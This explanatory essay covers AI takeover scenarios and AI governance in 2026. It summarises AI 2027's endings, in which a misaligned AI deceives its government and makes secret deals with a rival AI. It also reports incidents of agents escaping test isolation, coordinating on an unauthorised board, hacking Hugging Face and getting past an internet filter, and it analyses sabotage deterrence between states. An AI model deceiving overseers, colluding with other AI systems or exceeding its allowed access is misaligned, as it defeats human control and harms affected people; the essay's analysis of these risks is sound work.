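By mid-2028 China also has a superintelligent system, DeepCent-2. It is misaligned, but it has persuaded China's leaders that it isn't. In July it secretly approaches Safer-4, admits that it cares nothing for China, and asks what Safer-4 will offer in return for its cooperation.

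The two systems divide the future roughly in proportion to their strength. Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and can do almost anything it wants on Earth, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest of the resources in space. In exchange for a few per cent more, DeepCent-2 will let the United States overthrow the Chinese government. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a decoy, an attractive peace treaty that both governments then sign.

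Neither system trusts the other, so they need a way to enforce the bargain. They design a new AI, again called Consensus-1, whose first duty is to uphold the treaty regardless of later orders or retraining. They also design chips that can run only this AI. Both countries replace their old chips at the same pace, so that neither can gain by backing out halfway. They don't have to find every chip, because once most of the chips on each side run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack the other country would first have to win something like a civil war against its own machines.

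Around 2030, pro-democracy protests break out in China, and the government's AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. A bloodless coup and elections follow. Countries then join a federal world government that carries the United Nations' name but is obviously under American control. This government is a singleton in Bostrom's sense. It results from a treaty, but China's leaders signed without knowing the real terms, so it resembles a conquest more than a world government by consent.

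To most people, the two endings would look much the same until 2030. In both, AI manages the economy so well that people are happy to lose their jobs, and the two superpowers make peace and install Consensus-1. An ordinary voter could not reliably tell whether the American AI was serving the committee or itself.

### Congress, the courts and the other companies

Congress and the courts do little in either ending. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a note that both institutions are too slow, too badly informed, and too divided or deferential to the President. That is believable for the few weeks in which the committee decides about Agent-4, but less so for the following year. Legislators have issued subpoenas, many say stopping AI is their top priority, and in the slowdown ending candidates compete to be tough on OpenBrain, yet Congress passes little more than some payments to displaced workers.

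The merger also depends on nobody going to court. According to the same notes, it would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies' chief executives resisted. A lawsuit that delayed the transfer by even three months would have left OpenBrain level with DeepCent and without the computers it was counting on. The courts look weak partly because AI 2027 compensates everyone who has a good reason to sue.

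The assumption of a single leader is another that now looks less secure. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* observes that several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and places two rivals only a month behind OpenBrain. Close competitors would make it harder for one company to win the President's exclusive support, and after a vote to slow down, that company would lose its domestic lead almost at once.

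### Would everyone else stand still?

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, sets aside the question of when superintelligence will arrive. He objects that in the scenario, the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors and air filters.

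His main example is the biological attack. He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate testing by a factor of three, and modest improvements to people's immune systems by a factor of 1.5, which together make a factor of 18. If each patient would otherwise have infected 15 others, each would now infect fewer than one, and the outbreak would die out. Continuous monitoring for unfamiliar viruses would also make it hard to infect the world without anyone noticing. Buterin thinks a good chance that the attack would partly fail might be enough to deter an AI that already had a strong position, though he doesn't claim that people would win such a war easily.

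He makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Developers with good AI could find flaws in critical software before releasing it, and people could have their own loyal AI to help them recognise manipulation. All this works only if no single AI already controls the world's police forces and other physical defences, can disable them all at once, or has convinced people that they don't need them. Buterin concludes that helping one well-meaning project win could make everyone less safe, because nobody could resist its AI if it turned out to be misaligned. He would rather slow down the most advanced AI and spread defensive technology widely.

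Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that building one dominant AI is not the only path, that hostility to open models carries risks, and that a real takeover would probably be messier than the one in the story. But he points out that in the race ending nobody learns in time how to make a powerful AI loyal to anyone. The defensive technology would have to come from the same misaligned systems, or from companies that OpenBrain had already absorbed or driven out of business. He fears that a friendly AI six months behind would lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of each other, but he expects making an AI safe to set a company back by more than that.

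Tom Davidson, a co-author of *Three types of intelligence explosion*, answered in the same discussion that a six-month lag should be tolerable when a takeover needs years of building. The story's dates support him, since the robots and factories take until 2030. He added that this is a reason not to merge the American companies into one project. In August 2027, the American companies other than OpenBrain together have about half of the world's AI computing power, which is more than enough for a second-best AI. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain gets most of that computing power.

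Davidson also thought that OpenBrain's staff could catch an AI that was neglecting defence. They could ask it for the 50 most promising defensive projects, ask human experts for their own list, and treat any good idea the AI missed as a warning sign. Kokotajlo doubted that this would settle anything. He compared the staff's position to the public's position towards OpenAI. In his view, OpenAI could be doing far more to prevent a concentration of power, but people still don't agree that it has bad intentions. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, replied that OpenAI probably would change course if the government and most of civil society insisted. Kokotajlo conceded that things would be different if everyone at OpenBrain distrusted the AI, but he had imagined a few worried employees under leaders who trusted it.

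The years between Agent-5's arrival and the attack are long enough to build defences, but by then Agent-5 is advising the people who would have to order them. Preparations would therefore have a much better chance of succeeding if they started earlier, under companies and governments that did not all rely on one AI.

Buterin wrote that his arguments get stronger if superintelligence takes longer to arrive, and Kokotajlo agreed. The authors' forecasts have since moved later. They chose 2027 because they considered it the single most likely year, but when they published, Lifland's median for an AI that could outperform the best human coders was already 2030. In July 2025 AI Futures Project added a note saying that its updated median for that milestone was a year and a half later, though 2027 remained a serious possibility. A year later, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group was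 calling for governments to delay superintelligence until 2040.

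## The United States and its AI companies in 2026

In *AI 2027*, the US government gains control of the leading company by amending a defence contract. In early 2026, the real US government tried to change its terms for using Anthropic's AI, and the company refused. The dispute, which was still in court in late November, is a useful test of the scenarios, although no American company had the kind of lead they describe.

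The United States as a whole had a large lead in computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that in May 2025 the country had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the computing power available for AI, while China had 15%. Among American companies, the lead was small. Artificial Analysis, whose index combines several tests and covers only released models, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 53 points each on 7 September 2026. Three weeks later, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 had 58.

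### How outsiders found out

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company worked out only on 20 July that the attackers were probably its own agents, which had been undergoing a test of their hacking ability. METR, which investigated independently, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

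The scenarios usually assume that a project knows what its systems are doing and that outsiders do not. For several days in July, however, the victim knew about the attack while OpenAI did not know that it was responsible. Other incidents took much longer to become known.

| Incident | When it happened | Who learned of it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July, OpenAI on 20 July |
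| Anthropic's models breach three organisations during badly configured tests | From April | The public on 30 July |
| An AI company's system gets access to an Australian Medicare portal | June | The Australian government in September |
| Anthropic's agents submit 20 incomplete US visa applications | May to August | The public by mid-October |

Outsiders learned fastest when the victim noticed the damage and had a reason to announce it. In the Australian case, the delay was about three months. That is a long time in *AI 2027*, where the leading company's research multiplier rises from 10 to 50 between June and September.

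Four incidents are too few for a reliable average, and the list is biased towards short delays because it omits incidents that nobody has discovered yet. The systems in these incidents also left traces on other people's computers, which a rising research multiplier would not do.

Foreign spies might learn about a company's unreleased AI systems before the US government does. The FBI arrested an OpenAI employee accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. Nobody has publicly shown that a foreign state was behind it. But a rival could have learned more about OpenAI's unreleased systems from a working bug in that room than the US government learned from any incident in the table.

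### Pauses, and who gained from them

After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed parts of their work. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

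OpenAI paused its work more broadly in September. On the 20th, an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. Within days the company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

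In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole AI industry to slow down. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators without waiting for others to do so. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

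OpenAI matched the part of the proposal that does not require a company to fall behind. Coordinating the pace is harder because each company has to trust the others to slow down too. President Trump also opposed it, and CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes his reason as "Whoever wins AI wins".

No competitor clearly gained from the pauses. Anthropic moved ahead on the public index with Claude Opus 5.5, but it released that model on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's broader pause. Anthropic had also paused some of its own work over the summer. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and must have started work on it much earlier. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after lifting the hold on its big training run, and Axios reported later that month that OpenAI's annual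 revenue was growing fast.

This is some evidence that a company can stop for two weeks without losing its position, but little evidence about whether it could stop for six months. How much ground a company loses by pausing also depends on how fast its rivals are moving. A rival that carries on for two weeks makes three weeks of ordinary algorithmic progress at a research multiplier of 1.5, and almost a year's worth at a multiplier of 25. If companies do lose more ground by pausing as AI speeds up research, they practised in 2026 under unusually easy conditions.

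### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government had first tried to impose its will on a leading company in February, for reasons unrelated to slowing AI development. Anthropic had been the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks, according to Amodei's *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) In July 2025 the company had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

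On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until that Friday to accept. If he refused, Anthropic could lose its contract. Hegseth also threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Amodei called the last two threats contradictory, because one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential to national security. Both can be true, since an army may need a product and still regard its supplier's conditions as a danger. But the army couldn't expect to have the product if it carried out both threats at once.

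Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label, giving the military six months to switch to other systems. The formal letter arrived on 4 March. Anthropic read it as covering only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts and leaving the vast majority of customers unaffected (Amodei, 2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*).

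*Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) called the label "political theater". The prediction in its title turned out to be half right, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws and Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each in a separate court. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down the designation under the first law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a military system. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking out.

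The second law covers the risk that "any person" might do so. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not think the designation required hostile intent on Anthropic's part. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The judges found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought the second law required malicious intent too.

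On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has, since 2018, reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

Neither side has changed its position. On 20 November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk because it ruled out weapons development and battle-management software. Those restrictions are much broader than the two exceptions Anthropic says it asked for. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which reports his remarks, adds that the military kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks broke down. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November at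 a valuation of almost $2 trillion, about ten thousand times the value of its Pentagon contract.

The company could afford to refuse because most of its customers were elsewhere. A firm that depended on defence contracts would have found it much harder. Excluding Anthropic also gave the Pentagon no control over what the company builds, so it was close to the opposite of a takeover. But the exclusion may make other companies more obedient. Courthouse News Service's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) reports that, when Hegseth issued his ultimatum, Anthropic was the last of its peers not to supply its technology to a new internal military network. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) reports that the September ruling allows the government to exclude other American suppliers whose restrictions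 interfere with its operations.

Anthropic's chief executive went to court, unlike the chief executives in *AI 2027*, and the company won one of its two cases. But the first judgment took almost six months, and the other case was still open after more than eight months. In a takeoff that reached superintelligence in one year, the dispute would have lasted most of that year.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

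Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Its best-known power lets the president require a company to accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. During the Covid pandemic, Trump used the Act to make General Motors produce ventilators. The Act also lets the government make loans and purchases to expand an industry, and demand information. In January 2024, the Biden administration relied on the Act to make AI developers report the results of their safety tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*).

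Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that whether the government could have used the Act to force Anthropic to give way depends on what exactly it demanded, and that the law's ambiguities could help either side. An order to supply the existing model to the government ahead of other customers would resemble the Act's ordinary use. But the Act's regulations let a company turn down a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could argue that its limits on use are such terms. An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks would be harder to justify, because a company may also turn down an order for something it does not supply. The lawyers Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) describe the threat to make Anthropic redesign its product's safety features as probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American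 history.

The Defense Production Act does not let the president take over a company. The original version included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The Steel Seizure case makes it hard for the president to fill the gap on his own authority. In April 1952 Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills, so that a strike would not interrupt supplies for the war in Korea. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. A president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to seize private property, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power for labour disputes in 1947. The plan in *AI 2027* to hand rival companies' data centres to the leader would face the same problem.

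Congress could still pass a law that permits a seizure, provided the government pays the owners. A court might also rule too late. The Steel Seizure case took eight weeks, which was unusually fast, and a president who needed only a company's model, rather than its factories, might have copied it by then.

The government can also use the Defense Production Act as a threat to get something the Act doesn't let it order. In November 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that Hegseth and his deputy had discussed using the Act as leverage to make the chipmaker Nvidia take back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive. The Act gives nobody the power to appoint a chief executive, but an official told the newspaper that the government could make Nvidia shift production to military projects, which would have cut into its profits. The company reinstated Huang on 23 November, after Trump called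 in to a board meeting. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*, a Pentagon official denied that the conversations took place. A person familiar with the board's thinking said the board had not felt threatened.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a little-known provision, could help AI companies slow down together. Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* explains that Section 708 gives them some protection if the president initiates the agreement and the attorney general finds it necessary for national defence. Trump has used the provision for munitions and nuclear energy. Amodei's proposal for industry coordination might qualify, but only under a president who wanted the industry to slow down.

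### From a promise to a shareholding

The government tried several milder ways to influence AI companies in the autumn. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

Five days later he created the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the force has 120 days to recommend how to oversee the technology, which gives it until early February 2027. Clayton is considering whether to require companies to report incidents, and he cited the visa applications as a reason. This requirement would directly address the summer's delays, at least for incidents that the companies themselves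 had noticed.

The administration has also discussed becoming a shareholder in OpenAI. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) described the talks in July. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking in September, a 5% stake would be worth $70 billion. When *TIME* asked Trump whether the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might". The government had already done this with Intel, paying $8.9 billion for 9.9% of its shares in 2025. That was one of 43 such deals in Trump's second term, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

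| Form of influence | Example | What the government has gained |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promise | The September accord | Pledges it cannot enforce |
| Coordination | The Super Intelligence Force | Recommendations, due in early 2027 |
| Choice of supplier | Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work | A military supply chain without Claude, and no say over the company |
| Compulsory order | The threat to use the Defense Production Act | Nothing from Anthropic |
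| Minority stake | The talks with OpenAI | Nothing yet |
| Majority ownership or seizure | Proposals from the left | Nothing |

The arrangements in the table range from a promise to ownership, but government control does not rise steadily across them. The government has no seat on Intel's board, so its shares give it less control over the company than one large order under the Defense Production Act might. A president who wanted to direct an AI project would probably have more influence through orders and contracts than through 5% of the shares.

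### Should the state own the companies?

Aschenbrenner expected the government to merge the leading companies into a state project by 2027 or 2028. By 2026 the idea had supporters with very different politics. Altman said in March that it might be better if the government built AGI, but he didn't think this was likely on the current path. Futurism also quotes Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, warning AI companies that they would invite nationalisation if they took away white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military.

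The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to seize the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that its owners can't be trusted with it. He cites an Anthropic researcher who sees a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade. Ackerman sees no case for leaving a technology in private hands if the people building it think it could do that. He hopes the government can use the Defense Production Act to seize the companies.

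The Act is poorly suited to this because the power to requisition is gone, and the Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property. Paying the market price would be very expensive, since Anthropic and OpenAI together were worth more than $3 trillion by the latest valuations, over a hundred times what the government had spent on all 43 of its shareholdings.

Ackerman objects that AI is becoming part of the security state, but his plan to seize the companies would put it under the same president and defence secretary who demanded the use of Claude for all lawful purposes. If the government had owned Anthropic in February, nobody at the company could have refused. The company's ability to refuse was a fragile restraint, because it depended on a few executives who could change their minds, but public ownership would remove it and might not replace it.

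The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett make a more moderate case, which The Business Times' *Who should own AI?* summarises and then disputes. They compare AI to nuclear technology, which states control because it can produce electricity or bombs. They also fear that a handful of very rich companies will turn their wealth into political power. They think the public deserves a share of the profits because decades of publicly funded research made AI possible.

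*Who should own AI?* replies that a state can fence off uranium but not software, which has already spread to millions of laptops. This is a good argument against nationalising AI in general, but a weaker one against nationalising the few companies at the frontier, because their newest systems have not spread and need large data centres to train. The article concedes that the case for state control is strongest for these companies, but predicts that state-owned companies would be slower and less capable. Someone who wants AI to develop more slowly might see that as an advantage, unless China continued at full speed.

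Adam Thierer opposes any government ownership of AI companies in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He rejects both Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the public own half of each large AI company and the small stakes the administration has discussed. He argues that people discover which ideas work through competition, and that if the government owned part of the industry, officials would end up choosing firms and technical approaches themselves. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. Several companies were close together in 2026, which strengthens his argument, but it would be much weaker if one pulled far ahead.

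In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (2026), Yash Kalash argues that the debate over nationalisation is already out of date. He writes that nationalisation usually starts with shareholdings, subsidies, military purchasing, export controls and national-security vetoes rather than a seizure, and that by this definition it has begun. He points to similar moves abroad, such as reports that India may take a small stake in the AI company Sarvam in return for public support.

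His definition of nationalisation is too broad to be of much use here, because it would mean the United States nationalised its farms and aircraft makers long ago. In 2026 the US government did not command any of the leading AI companies. It could not make Anthropic change its terms, and the companies decided for themselves whether to pause.

Kalash argues more persuasively that a company might gladly give up 5% of its shares as political insurance, because a government that profits from the company has less reason to investigate it or break it up. He would put any shares in a separate public fund with little or no voting power and give the government no special say over what the models produce. Such a fund could share out the wealth from AI, but it would not help the government learn what a company's systems were doing or stop a company that had pulled too far ahead.

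## Superintelligence Strategy: rivals sabotage the leader

A government can pressure its own AI companies through contracts, orders and shareholdings. It can't use these on a company in a rival country, but it can attack the company's computers if it fears the company. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to do this to any project that is about to give a rival dominance. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI systems.

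### A standoff over data centres

Superintelligence Strategy treats an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without human researchers, as the most worrying bid for dominance. A state that keeps control of the resulting AI may soon be able to disarm its rivals, but if it loses control, the AI may threaten everyone, including that state's allies. A rival therefore has reason to disable the project whichever outcome it expects. Since every state can foresee this, none should expect its rivals to let it complete a recursion.

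A worried state would follow an escalation ladder, starting with covert sabotage, then moving to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with mild attacks gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether they are enough.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already argued in *TIME* in 2023 that countries should agree to halt frontier AI development and be willing to bomb a data centre used to break the agreement. MAIM can start without an agreement, because each state acts for its own safety.

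Hendrycks and his co-authors claim that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the claim by pointing out that frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. These points show that states could sabotage a rival, but not that they would, or that fear of sabotage is holding anyone back. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), asks why states were not already threatening or sabotaging AI projects, apart from restricting exports. Perhaps no project had come close enough to dominance to provoke an attack, or perhaps governments did not believe in the danger. Only the first explanation is compatible with MAIM, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which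 is right.

The name is a play on mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it. Under MAD, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to stop a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They complain that critics judge MAIM by the standards of MAD, although a saboteur does not need weapons that can survive a first strike. They also say MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that they can verify. However, the comparison with Iran makes MAIM look better than it should, because the United States and China, unlike Iran, could respond with nuclear weapons.

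### Why a promise would not be enough

Rivals may not be able to rely on a promise by the leading state to leave them alone. James Fearon, who doubts that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, explained the problem with such promises in a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War is destructive, so there is normally some division of the stakes that both sides would prefer to fighting. But a state that is growing stronger cannot commit itself to respecting that division later, when it could get more. The declining state may therefore fight now because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack.

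Suppose two states are competing for territory and influence worth 100 points in all. Each would have a 50% chance of winning a war today. The winner would take everything, and each side would lose 15 points from the fighting, so the follower can expect 50 − 15 = 35 points from fighting now. Once the leader has superintelligence, its chance of winning rises to 90%, and it could expect 90 − 15 = 75 points from a war. It would reject any settlement that gave it less than 75, so the follower would get at most 25.

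| What the follower does | What it can expect |
|---|---|
| Accepts equal shares, and the leader keeps its promise | 50 |
| Fights now | 35 |
| Waits until the leader has superintelligence | 25 at most |

Both states would do better with equal shares than with a war worth only 35 points to each. But the follower fights because it knows the leader would gain at least 25 points by breaking its promise later.

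Fighting now is sure to be better than waiting when the shift in power is larger than the combined damage a war would do to both sides. Here the shift is 40 points and the combined damage is 30. If a war did more than 20 points of damage to each side, waiting could be better. A nuclear war might easily do more damage than everything the two states are competing for is worth, so neither has a reason in this example to start one deliberately. But the follower does have a reason to look for a less destructive way to prevent the shift, and sabotage might be one.

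The example treats the leader's rise as outside the leader's control, but in an AI race the leader decides whether to start a recursion. If it were certain that the follower would fight, it would hold back, because holding back gives it 50 points and a war gives it 35. This is the best argument for MAIM, but it works only if the follower can see what the leader is doing and the leader believes the threat.

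Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) argues that the state that starts such a war usually still has the strongest military but expects a deep and irreversible decline. When there are only two great powers, he thinks the somewhat weaker one may also attack, since it has only one opponent to beat.

AI might make a promise binding. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, suggests that the United States could instruct its AI never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to build an AI without this safeguard. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit. China would also need to know that the AI followed the instruction. In *AI 2027*, it takes two superintelligent systems to design a third that both sides can rely on, and by then it is too late to prevent a race.

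### Seeing the bid in time

MAIM can keep the peace only if rivals roughly agree on what counts as a bid for dominance, can detect one in time, and are able to stop it. A state that holds back must also have reason to believe that the others will too.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, and judge that four are missing for AI and three are doubtful. One of the missing features is visibility. A nuclear missile is unmistakable once it is in the air, but states might hide AI projects by building data centres underground or spreading training across many sites. Even a project that works in the open may not reveal how dangerous its AI has become. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of them are often badly wrong.

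Even developers have trouble predicting what their own models will be able to do. Abecassis points out that they could not predict how good their next model would be at finding software vulnerabilities, and that they can improve a model considerably after its main training ends. A foreign government has to judge the same things from stolen documents and the opinions of people it is spying on.

A rival could look for several signs. Leading researchers might stop publishing, as Western physicists did during the Second World War. A company might keep its best model to itself, or shift chips from serving customers to research. All of these have innocent explanations. For example, a company may hold back a model because it is unsafe. The best evidence would be internal records showing AI systems choosing and running experiments with little human supervision.

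Even a good intelligence agency would raise many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose 10 of 100 large AI projects are real bids. An agency that recognises 90% of the real bids, and wrongly suspects 20% of the other projects, will raise 27 alarms, 18 of them false. A government that attacked after every alarm would be wrong two times out of three.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND have warned of premature attacks for this reason. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold worries that a sudden jump in capability could catch a state unprepared. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that both dangers are real, but reply that they come from the race and would exist without MAIM. That is fair, but it doesn't solve the problem for MAIM, because a state can't respond to a bid it can't see.

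Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to help here, because a state could use it to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because the threat only works if the state can detect violations, and it needs inspections to detect them. The state could demand inspections by making a threat unrelated to AI, but he knows of no precedent for that, and states have good reason to resist blackmail. Spying partly solves the detection problem for as long as the companies' security is poor.

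### Agreeing on what counts as a bid

Hendrycks's example of a red line is thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Wildeford and Delaney object that there may never be a clear moment when a project crosses it. A state could advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. Progress could also be this gradual without anyone planning it. In *AI 2027*, the leading company's research speeds up over many months, and people remain nominally in charge throughout.

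Abecassis thinks a line at full automation would also leave very little room for error, since a recursion could produce decisive weapons before anyone had identified it and responded. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion would take months to years in most projections, and that rivals could agree on earlier lines once they had inspections. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. These are easier to watch, though limiting them would also delay useful AI.

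Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, but they have never said how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test them. Laws often use vague words such as "reasonable" and still constrain people. That comparison is weaker, because there is no court to decide for the United States and China when a training run has gone too far, as there is to decide what was reasonable.

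The American nuclear threat also poses a problem for MAIM because Wildeford and Delaney cite the same policy, as stated in the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear review, as a reason for China not to sabotage American AI. If a vague threat can deter an attack on the American power grid, it can probably also deter an attack on American data centres. MAIM depends on vague threats working better for a state that wants to stop a project than for a state that wants to protect one.

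If talks fail to clarify the limits, Hendrycks and Khoja expect early, minor attacks to do so by showing the target that it has gone too far. They also say that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. But it is hard for an attack to be both anonymous and a clear warning. A company whose training run fails for no apparent reason may blame a software bug, and even if it finds sabotage, it cannot tell whose limit it has crossed. A state that wants to make its limit clear has to reveal that it carried out the attack, which risks retaliation.

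### Stopping the project

Sabotage may only delay an AI project, whereas nuclear weapons reliably destroy what they hit. Abecassis notes that developers monitor training closely and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. An AI project may use different kinds of hardware in buildings owned by different companies, and operators who notice an attack can switch off the power before it spreads. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotage each other's projects, which slows both projects but doesn't stop them.

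Sabotage might only need to delay the leader. A leader that is three months ahead and loses four months to sabotage is no longer the leader. Abecassis thinks the threat of delay is too weak to deter a state seeking world dominance, but a delay may still give the follower enough time to catch up. The follower gains nothing, however, if the leader's attacks slow it down just as much. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that stealing the leader's model also counts as a kind of maiming, because it narrows the capability gap.

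Rehman and his colleagues raise a problem that would remain even if sabotage usually worked. A state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. In the earlier example, each side gets 50 points if the balance survives, and the leader gets 75 if its project succeeds. If sabotage makes the project fail and the leader loses nothing else, it gets 50, the same as if it had never tried, so it loses nothing by trying.

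Now suppose that successful sabotage also destroys equipment worth 10 points to the leader. A sabotaged leader ends up with 40 points, and it will hold back only if it thinks the attack has more than a 71% chance of working. If the follower gives up 5 points to attack and would otherwise end up with 25, it gains from attacking whenever the chance of success is above 20%. Between 20% and 71%, the leader goes ahead and the follower attacks, so states may use sabotage even when the threat of it doesn't deter the leader.

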